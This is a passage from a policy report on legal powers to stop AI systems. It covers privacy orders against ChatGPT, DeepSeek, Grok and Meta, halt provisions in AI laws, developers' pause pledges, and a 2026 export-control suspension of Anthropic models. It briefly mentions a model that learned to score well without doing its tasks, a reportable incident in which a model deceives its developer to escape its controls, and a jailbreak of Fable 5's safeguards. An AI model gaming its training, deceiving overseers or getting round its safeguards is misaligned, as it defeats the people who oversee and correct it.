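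After *Tahoe-Sierra*, a 180-day moratorium with a plan to write rules should rarely require compensation. The Kansas ban is harder to defend as a planning delay, but the owner can still use the land for something else, which the Lake Tahoe owners could not do. A company that had begun building would have a better claim. State law may also protect it if it already has final permits.

These measures limit AI training only indirectly, and they don't require any training run to stop for a safety review. Voters were mainly concerned about electricity, water, noise and land, so a data centre can meet the new rules even if a company uses it to train a dangerous model. Training can also continue in existing buildings or move to another town. *Data Centers on the Ballot* suggests that the limits may even help the owners of existing data centres by reducing new competition. Similar limits in enough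 places could slow the growth of computing power and so delay larger training runs.

### What depends on a licence

A sponsor has to apply to the FDA before starting a trial, so the FDA can review the evidence and stop the trial if the evidence is not good enough. American developers of frontier models generally need no licence, so a regulator may have neither the evidence nor an application to refuse.

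A licence also makes it easier to leave the burden of proof on the company after a suspension. Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems before it could get its permits back. If a company needs no permit, the government usually has to justify restricting what it does.

Permits also make enforcement simpler. A police officer could impound a Cruise car operating on a suspended permit without judging whether its software was safe. AI developers have no comparable permit to suspend. Pausing federal grants, as was done for virus research, would have little effect on the leading AI companies because they do not depend on those grants.

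A legislature can grant some of these powers without creating a licensing system. It can require developers to report dangerous test results, set penalties for hiding information and let an official order an immediate stop, as some AI laws adopted since 2024 do. But the official would still have to learn of the danger in time.

A licensing system does not guarantee a prompt halt either. The FAA had approved the 737 MAX and was reluctant to ground it after the second crash, even as other countries did so. An agency that had approved an AI model would have a similar reason to defend its decision.

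## 2023 to 2026: data protection and content regulators order AI systems stopped

AI developers rarely need a permit to release a chatbot, but almost all of them handle personal data, and European regulators can order a company to stop processing it. The first enforceable halts on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) therefore came from privacy law. Governments later used obscenity laws in the same way. These laws predate ChatGPT, and regulators who used them did not have to show that a model had dangerous capabilities.

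### The powers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It covers almost any use of information about an identifiable person, including training a model on web pages that mention people and storing what users type into a chatbot. A company needs a legal basis for each use, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. The GDPR also binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

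Under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, a national data protection authority can impose a temporary or permanent limit on the use of personal data, including a ban. It does not need a court's permission, and the article does not require irreparable harm. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

When a company has its main European base in one country, that country's data protection authority normally leads any cross-border case. Under this arrangement, called the one-stop shop, the Irish regulator leads cases involving many American technology companies. Article 66 of the GDPR makes an exception for emergencies. If another country's authority sees an urgent need to protect people's rights, it can act on its own territory for up to three months. It can then ask the European Data Protection Board, on which all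 the national authorities sit, for an urgent decision. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, used this procedure in 2023 to temporarily ban Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, from targeting advertisements at Norwegians based on their behaviour. The Board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area that October.

In urgent cases, Ireland's data protection regulator can ask the High Court to "suspend, restrict or prohibit" the use of personal data under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018 (Silicon Republic, *DPC says X has paused processing EU user data after court order*, 2024). In Brazil, a general law on administrative procedure lets officials take precautionary measures against an imminent risk before hearing from the company.

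### Italy bans ChatGPT for 29 days

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. In February 2023 it ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data because of the risks to children. Its next order was against OpenAI.

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have revealed subscribers' names, e-mail addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. Ten days later the Garante's president temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. He acted alone under an urgent procedure, and Il Foglio (2023) notes that his order would lapse unless the four-member board confirmed it within a month. The board did so on 8 April.

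Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) gives the grounds for the ban:

- OpenAI had not properly informed users, or other people whose data it had collected, about what it did with the data;
- it had no legal basis for using the data to train its models;
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people;
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13.

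All four problems had existed since ChatGPT's launch four months earlier, so it is unclear why the Garante could not wait for its board to meet. The lawyer Carlo Blengino made this objection in an online discussion that Benedetto (2023) quotes, and complained that the order did not explain its urgency. A court asked for an interim measure would have wanted to know why it was urgent.

OpenAI had 20 days to respond, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate. The order had banned only data processing, but OpenAI could not run ChatGPT for Italians without processing what they typed.

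The Garante and OpenAI met by video on 5 April. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine measures and committed the regulator to suspending the ban as soon as OpenAI had carried out the first seven, due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data for training, let them object, and correct false information about them, or delete it if correction was technically impossible. It also had to ask users their age and stop relying on its contract with them as the legal basis for training. The other two measures, a plan for more reliable age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media, were due in May.

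These conditions for lifting the order were unusually precise. On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* mentions a more visible privacy policy and a new form that lets people refuse to have their data used in training.

Some of the changes were weaker than the Garante had asked for. OpenAI was still studying how to correct false statements and so far only offered ways to submit a request. Its age check relied on the date of birth users entered, and those aged 13 to 17 only had to confirm that a parent had agreed.

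The Garante had even more trouble with the measures due after the ban ended. OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers without first agreeing the content with the Garante, which objected strongly. In late September OpenAI said it would hire an outside company to verify ages. The Garante had reserved the right to impose another urgent ban but did not do so.

### The Court of Rome annuls the later fine

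In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to run the campaign properly. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled it a year later.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should have transferred its case against OpenAI to Ireland once the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base in February 2024. OpenAI had opened the subsidiary while the case was under way. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before the recognition, but the judge found no legal basis for treating them differently. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

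The judgment did not affect the 2023 ban, since OpenAI had challenged only the fine. But it means that in future the Garante would normally have to rely on Article 66, with its three-month limit, to act against a company with a European base outside Italy. It can still act alone against companies with no European base. According to Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children*, the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, had no office in the EU when the Garante fined it in July 2026.

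The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the fine was the only final European decision on ChatGPT's launch, but credits the temporary ban with changing a product that hundreds of millions of people used. The ban depended much less on a court than the fine did, because OpenAI complied instead of challenging it.

### DeepSeek: a ban without conditions for return

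In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot gained millions of downloads within days, according to Garante Privacy (2026). On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies running it for information. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had withdrawn the app from Italian stores and were not subject to the GDPR.

The Garante found that Italians who already had accounts could still use the website, and on 30 January it banned the companies from processing their data. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) criticises the companies' reply for not answering the regulator's main questions. The companies' privacy policy was available only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data. They stored the data in China without the required safeguards and had not appointed a representative in the EU.

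The order against DeepSeek describes the ban as definitive, but also as an urgent measure while the investigation continues, and gives no conditions for lifting it. OpenAI had asked for a meeting within days and received a list of things to fix. DeepSeek's owners denied that the law applied to them, so they had little reason to ask how to comply. In South Korea, by contrast, DeepSeek withdrew its app from app stores in February 2025 on the regulator's advice, revised its privacy policy and brought the app back in April.

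Italy's ban on DeepSeek may not have kept the service out of the country completely, although Cross-Border Data Forum's article reports that the ban was still in force in March 2026 and describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded. In December 2025 Italy's consumer authority closed a separate case after DeepSeek promised to warn users, in Italian, that its answers could be wrong. Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes banners on the registration page and in the chat, which suggests that some people in Italy could still reach them. The order also did not cover copies of DeepSeek's leading model, whose weights the company had published.

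### Three countries block Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that they could get Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Some of the people were children. Three governments in Southeast Asia blocked it:

- **Indonesia** blocked Grok on 10 January under a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep out prohibited content, including pornography. The communications ministry restored access on 1 February, after X had made written commitments, and warned that it could block Grok again.
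- **Malaysia** followed on 11 January under its 1998 communications law, which prohibits obscene content. The regulator had already sent X and xAI two notices and objected that their answers relied mainly on users to report abuse. It lifted the block on 23 January, once X had added safeguards.
- **The Philippines** blocked Grok in mid-January, relying on laws against cybercrime and child abuse material, and agreed to restore access within about a week.

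The governments did not need xAI's cooperation, because internet providers carried out the blocks. But users could get around the blocks with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The blocks probably contributed to this decision, but British, European and Californian officials were also pressuring X. Despite the new limits, journalists could still obtain sexualised images in early February, by which time all three blocks had ended.

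Brazil treated the same problem as a data protection matter. Its data protection authority, the ANPD, had run its own repeated tests of Grok and found that some of the results fell within its powers. This approach makes sense because a fake nude of a real person uses that person's image. It also lets a data protection authority act on what a model produces as well as what went into it.

### Ireland takes X to court over training data

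On 7 May 2024, X began using its European users' public posts to train Grok. Users who did not want this had to opt out in their settings. X's European base was in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission was responsible for the case.

In August the Commission applied to the High Court under section 134, a power it had never used before. Law Society of Ireland's *X halts data processing for AI model* (2024) explains that to use this power, the Commission must consider that there is an urgent need to protect people's rights. The court never decided whether there was one. On 8 August, the same week, X agreed to stop using the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). Irish Legal News' *X to suspend use of EU users' data for training AI chatbot* describes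 this undertaking as voluntary. On 4 September X made the undertaking permanent and the court struck out the case, the Data Protection Commission (2024) announced.

X gave its undertaking voluntarily, but the promise was enforceable because a company that breaks an undertaking to a court can be in contempt. The quick settlement spared the Commission the risk of losing, but it also meant that no judge ruled on whether a company may train a model on public posts by default.

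The undertaking covered less than three months of posts. According to Syrenis, a privacy software company, X also promised to delete the data. But X did not have to withdraw any model, and xAI released a new version, Grok-2, five days after the first undertaking. In April 2025 the Commission opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' posts to train Grok.

### Brazil's order against Meta

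On 22 May 2024 Meta announced that it might use Brazilians' public posts, photographs and captions to train generative AI. The Brazilian Report (2024) describes the opt-out procedure as complicated, requiring several clicks. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to suspend the relevant part of its privacy policy and stop using personal data for this purpose in all its products. The order also protected people who did not use Meta's services, as Campos Thomaz's *ANPD orders precautionary suspension of processing of personal data for Meta AI* (2024) notes.

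The ANPD applied a test much like a court's. Rede Onda Digital quotes it as finding an imminent risk of serious harm to people's fundamental rights that would be irreparable or difficult to repair. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Faces Suspension of AI Data Training in Brazil* reports that the authority also doubted whether Meta had an adequate legal basis. The irreparable-harm argument is stronger here than in the ChatGPT case because developers cannot reliably remove one person's data from a model after training.

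Meta faced a fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,800) for each day it disobeyed the order. The company earned roughly that much every two seconds, so the fine alone can hardly explain why it complied. Meta also had to worry about its relationship with the regulator of one of its largest markets.

The ANPD could not observe Meta's training runs, so it required written proof of compliance. According to Campos Thomaz (2024), a Brazilian law firm, Meta had to submit its amended privacy policy and a declaration that it had stopped using the data, signed by its data protection officer, an executive or a legal representative. A false declaration would expose Meta to further penalties but would be hard for anyone outside the company to detect.

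In mid-July Meta withdrew its generative AI features from Brazil while it negotiated, although the order concerned only training. The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after 59 days, when Meta agreed to a compliance plan. The company promised to notify users before training began and to offer a simpler way to object, including for people without accounts. It also had to exclude the data of users under 18 until the ANPD finished its examination.

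### A German court refuses to stop Meta

Meta had similar plans in Europe. In June 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded it to pause them without issuing an order. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's article, over the following year Meta wrote clearer notices, made it easier to object, removed identifying details from the data and filtered the model's output.

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts on 27 May. A consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction, and the court refused it on 23 May. After a brief review of the law, the judges concluded that Meta's plan was probably legal.

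They accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training its models. Meta needed large amounts of data, which it could not fully anonymise, and they saw no milder method that would have worked as well. The posts were already public and search engines could find them. Meta would remove direct identifiers such as names and e-mail addresses, and users could object or make their posts private.

The association also relied on the EU's Digital Markets Act, which generally requires the largest platforms to obtain consent before combining a person's data from different services. The judges thought Meta was not combining a person's data in this way, because it would put fragments from both platforms into one training dataset without linking those about the same person.

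Opponents argued that Meta could not remove the data from a trained model. This is a good argument that the harm would be irreparable, but the association also had to show that Meta was acting illegally. The Irish regulator had reviewed the plan and decided not to intervene, which made that harder to show.

The Cologne ruling was only provisional, but it discouraged others. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had begun an urgent procedure against Meta under Article 66 and dropped it within days. In August a court in Schleswig rejected a Dutch foundation's similar request because the foundation had waited too long to make it.

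### Fast orders with limited reach

| Halt | Time to the halt | Length | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | 10 days after the data breach | 29 days | Added privacy notices, objection forms and an age question |
| DeepSeek in Italy | 2 days after the Garante's first questions | Still in force in March 2026 | Little, as it had already withdrawn its app |
| Grok in Southeast Asia | About two weeks after the images spread | One to three weeks | Limited the editing of pictures of real people |
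| X's training data in Ireland | Three months after X began, but within days of the court application | Permanent | Gave up the posts from those months |
| Meta's training data in Brazil | Six weeks after Meta's announcement | 59 days | Improved its notices and objection form and excluded children's data |

A regulator can therefore stop a particular use of data for training within days. These halts were fast largely because the evidence was public. Officials could read a privacy policy, count the clicks needed to object or look at the images on X. But they would need the developer's help, or access to the model and skilled testers, to find out whether a model could plan a cyberattack.

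The companies that wanted to return quickly knew what to fix, as Boeing did, and could rewrite a notice or add a form in a few weeks. Removing a dangerous capability from a model may be much harder.

None of the orders stopped AI training altogether. X and Meta could continue to train models on other data, and no regulator told them to switch off any processors. OpenAI had to keep ChatGPT out of Italy but could still develop its next model in the United States. A data regulator has no obvious way to stop a training run that uses only lawfully obtained data.

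The European Data Protection Board went further in a December 2024 opinion, accepting that an authority may sometimes order a company to delete a model it developed with unlawfully processed data. No authority did so in any of these cases. Deletion would do more than any of these orders to contain a dangerous model, but whether an authority could order it would depend on how the developer had obtained the data, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

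The Garante's list of grounds against ChatGPT suggests that a regulator worried about a model's capabilities could often find a privacy violation to justify stopping it. But the company could then correct the violation and demand that the regulator lift the ban, and the model would return to use with the same dangerous capabilities. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead bases some of its powers on the risks that the model itself poses.

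## 2024 to 2026: powers to stop a model in the new AI laws

Since 2023, governments, standards bodies and companies have issued dozens of AI laws and policies, but few let anyone stop a model. Perez examined forty of them to see which do.

### A survey of forty instruments

Perez chose instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including national laws, international texts, technical standards and company policies. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and laws that only forbid a certain output, such as deepfakes. For each instrument, he recorded its provisions on halting, who holds the power or duty, and what would be halted. He counted a provision if it gave a public authority the power to order a halt, obliged a private party to carry one out, or required a system to have a built-in way to stop.

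Only seven of the forty have a binding provision of any of these kinds: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Korean acts, two Chinese measures and a California law on labelling AI content. Three (the AI Act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act) provide a way to stop an AI system while it is running. The other four allow a service to be suspended or someone's right to use it to be ended. Only one binding provision, in the AI Act, applies to the general-purpose model underneath such systems.

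The proportion depends heavily on what is counted. Perez counts thirteen American statutes on companion chatbots separately, although they share one row of his table and none requires a halt. Counting them as one reduces the total to 28. About a dozen of those are standards, company policies or political statements, which nobody would expect to contain a binding halt. Seven of the remaining laws, which number about fifteen and are all binding, have some provision for a halt, or nearly half.

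Some of Perez's coding decisions are also debatable. He counts a Korean minister's power to order a company to "cease or correct" a violation, because complying may force the company to stop providing its system. A Texas court's injunction against further violations of that state's AI law could have the same effect, but he leaves it out as a general enforcement remedy. He includes the California law that gives a developer 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling, even though the model keeps running for everyone else and the missing label may be unrelated to any danger.

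The survey's choice of laws matters more than its coding. It leaves out the privacy law that stopped ChatGPT in Italy and the permit rules that stopped Cruise's cars. The survey therefore shows that the new AI laws contain few provisions for stopping AI, but it doesn't show that governments have little power to do so.

### National authorities in the EU

The AI Act regulates AI systems much like other products. Each country has market surveillance authorities, the kind of regulator that takes unsafe toys and machines off the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, such an authority acts in stages:

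1. If it has sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority must tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days.
3. If the company does not do enough, the authority must take provisional measures to restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system in its own country.
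4. The authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object, or 30 days if the system uses a practice that the Act forbids. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the system too.

The authority does not have to prove irreparable harm, but it can normally act only if someone has breached the Act. Article 82 also lets it act against high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, even if they comply.

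For now, the authorities have few rules to enforce. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The postponed rules include two that Perez counted. One requires high-risk systems to have a "'stop' button or a similar procedure", and the other requires a business to suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

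The Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* lists the kinds of non-compliance that an authority may report. Until late 2027, the authority will mostly have to rely on forbidden practices and breaches of the transparency rules. The list of forbidden practices will grow on 2 December 2026, when the EU bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

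The amendments also moved enforcement against the best-known chatbots from national authorities to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Article 75*, the Office is now solely responsible for enforcing the Act against most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. It is also responsible for AI built into very large online platforms. ChatGPT fits the first description, and Grok on X fits both. A national authority that suspects a violation must send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to decide whether to act, much longer than Italy took to issue its order against ChatGPT.

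### The Commission and general-purpose models

The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the Commission its own powers over general-purpose models. It may request that a developer:

- comply with its duties under the Act;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

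The Commission may request a withdrawal, the most drastic measure, whenever it is "necessary and appropriate". This is the loosest condition for any of the measures. A request to reduce a risk, for example, depends on an evaluation.

A developer that refuses such a request can be fined. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A rich developer might prefer to pay and keep its model available. The amendments give the AI Office a stronger tool against the chatbots and other systems it supervises. The new *Article 75c* lets it impose periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company disobeys. The Office might therefore do better to act against a chatbot than against the model behind it.

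Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model directly if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can bring in independent experts.

The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describe how much access to a model the European Commission can demand. This may include the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission may also require the developer to turn off logging, so that the developer cannot watch the tests. A regulator with this access could check, without relying on the developer's account, whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

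If a developer offers during talks with the AI Office to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make the offer binding and close the case. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, where companies offer remedies to end an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules. Under this procedure, a developer could promise to withhold a model until it had fixed a fault.

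### An interim measure without a court

The same procedural rules give the Commission a power close to a preliminary injunction. Under Article 5(3), it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings that may lead to a fine, and can keep a model off the market. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and if it finds, at first sight, that the developer has infringed the Act.

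The Commission can use this power without a judge's permission, even when the damage is not irreparable. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Perez's table omits this power, so it understates what the EU can do in an emergency.

Article 5(3) sets no time limit and no exit condition. The EU's Digital Services Act grants a similar power over online platforms, but orders under it must specify a period. The need for an infringement is another limit, although probably a small one. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger would often be an infringement in itself.

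It is less clear whether the power would survive a legal challenge. The Commission adopted the rules under two provisions of the AI Act that let it set arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines. The Act does not provide for interim measures against general-purpose models. Under the EU treaties, implementing rules can fill in the details of a law but cannot add essential new elements to it. A developer could argue that the power is such an addition and ask the EU courts to annul an order. The Commission could reply that the order is only an urgent version of the restriction Article 93 already allows.

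The Commission's powers over models are too new to have much of a record. It opened an investigation of X over Grok in January 2026, but under the Digital Services Act, so the case does not test those powers.

### Whether the AI Act can stop training

The AI Act is much weaker before a model is released. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service, and Article 2(6) excludes models that exist only for scientific research. According to one of the Act's recitals, the law should support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The European Commission also describes research and development before release as outside the Act.

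The exclusion may still be narrower than it looks. A company can put a system into service by using it itself, so on one reading the Act applies as soon as employees in the EU start working with a new model. But another recital exempts a developer's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It isn't clear whether this exemption covers a developer that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its next product.

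The Commission may also learn of a model before its training is complete. The Act sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach this threshold. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission took the view that a model's life cycle begins with its main training run.

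Knowing about a training run does not give the Commission the power to stop it. Withdrawal and recall make sense only for a model that is already available, and a developer told to stop training an unreleased one could rely on Article 2(8). The Commission would have a better argument for a pause to reduce the risk if the model were already on sale in Europe and the developer wanted to train it further. It would have almost no power over a company that trained a model in the United States and never offered it in Europe.

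### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024, California's legislature tried to cover training with SB 1047, a bill that applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and every modified version under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write down in advance when it would carry out a shutdown, and consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez notes that operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar capability.

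SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but it did not let an official order a shutdown. The attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction. The shutdown requirement also would not have covered copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

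A year later he signed SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The law doesn't let anyone order a halt after such a report, and the only injunction it provides is for whistleblowers.

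New York's RAISE Act was stricter at first. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A replacement that follows SB 53 more closely dropped this prohibition. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, and it too requires incident reports without allowing anyone to order a halt.

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, SB 315. Perez's table does not include it, so his count does not show whether the law contains a power to halt a model. He concludes that American state laws on AI generally require reporting, assessment or disclosure and do not give officials the power to interrupt a system.

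Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bills that would let federal officials order emergency halts, but Congress has not passed them. In June 2026 the government had to use export controls instead to stop two of Anthropic's models.

### China, Korea and Vietnam

Chinese regulators can suspend a generative AI service under measures that took effect in August 2023. A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the problem, for example by retraining the model. Regulators normally begin with a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to do so or if the circumstances are serious.

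Rules on chatbots that imitate people, in force since July 2026, also require a company that discovers a major security threat to limit the chatbot's functions or stop the service, and to keep the records. Perez finds this the only provision in any of the laws that even partly covers what a company must preserve when it stops a system. Regulators can also suspend new registrations or the service itself.

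These powers are mainly for controlling information. "Illegal content" includes political speech the government forbids, and a suspension stops the public from using the service but lets the company keep the model. The 2023 measures do not apply to companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so regulators cannot use them to stop a training run over what the model might be able to do.

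South Korea and Vietnam have powers that fit dangerous systems better. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The developer, provider or user who receives the request must comply unless there is good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because no particular agency is responsible for it.

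Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to correct, temporarily suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. The authorities can also order a suspension, a recall or a new assessment when necessary. Systems already in use when the law took effect have a transition period of 12 to 18 months, during which the authorities can stop any they determine to pose a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

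| Law | Who may halt | Training or deployment | Trigger | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National authority | Deployment | A risky system breaks the Act and the company does not correct it | None stated in the article |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Deployment | The halt is "necessary and appropriate" | None stated |
| EU procedural rules, Article 5(3) | European Commission | Deployment | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | None stated |
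| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer, or a court if the attorney general sued | Both | Conditions the developer wrote in advance, or a violation | None stated |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | Neither | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Neither | None | None |
| China, 2023 measures | Regulators | Deployment | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | None stated |
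| China, 2026 measures | The provider and regulators | Deployment | Major security threat, or refusal to correct a violation | None stated |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central agency | Deployment | Imminent harm to life or body | None stated |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developer, provider and state authorities | Deployment | Serious incident | None stated |

Most of these laws do not set conditions for lifting a halt. A developer that had to withdraw a model would therefore have to negotiate the terms of its return, and a regulator under pressure to lift the halt would have no agreed standard to point to.

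### When a promise to pause becomes enforceable

Several developers have voluntarily promised to halt or withhold models that pose too much risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework provides for withholding a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but not for stopping one already in use. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set limits. A government cannot normally enforce a company's policy just because the company has published it.

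SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that promises in its framework to pause under certain conditions breaks the law if it continues when those conditions are met. The attorney general can then sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law will impose a similar duty from 2027.

SB 53 is a weak way to obtain a halt because it provides for a penalty, not an order to stop, and $1 million is a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. The attorney general might try California's unfair competition law, which allows injunctions against unlawful business practices, but a judge would first have to accept that it applies.

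The promise's wording may also make it hard to enforce. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, but continued developing the model. To show that OpenAI had broken its promise, a lawyer would have to argue that being unable to rule out that a model has reached a threshold is the same as the model reaching it, and that OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards. OpenAI would have most of the evidence on both points.

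Outsiders may not notice when a developer pauses its work, or when it fails to. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had delayed its work twice that year. In February it undid part of a model's training after finding that the model had learned to score well without doing its tasks properly, and in April it froze some of its training environments.

The biggest weakness is that the developer can change the promise. Anthropic used to pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it adopted a policy that no longer committed it to pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. The July 2026 version describes three scenarios for what competitors are doing, and in two of them Anthropic commits to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". SB 53 allows changes like this if the developer publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change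 within 30 days. The attorney general could still sue over a breach that happened under the old framework, but could not enforce the old framework against later conduct.

A developer may also keep its most ambitious promises out of the document that the law makes binding. Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and describes its older safety policy as voluntary. Developers have good reason to do this, because making fewer binding promises reduces their exposure to penalties.

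Companies and governments can make more durable commitments. France's 1974 announcement about nuclear tests and X's undertaking to the Irish court were both legally binding. Similarly, the Commission can make a developer's commitments binding under Article 93 of the AI Act. The developer cannot then cancel them by rewriting its own policy, and if it breaks them, the Commission can reopen proceedings it has closed.

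## June 2026: the US government suspends two deployed models through export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both models. Congress designed these controls to keep sensitive goods and technology away from hostile countries. When the models were released, no American law written for frontier models let an official order a developer to withdraw one.

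### From launch to shutdown

The two products run on the same underlying model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against misuse, such as finding flaws in other people's software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a limited group of customers. Jailbreaking Fable 5, or getting around its safeguards, might therefore give someone the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for that group.

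Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly told the government that it had found a jailbreak. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* said the administration then tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. According to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not promise to pull the model. These accounts of the talks come mostly from the government's side.

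Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

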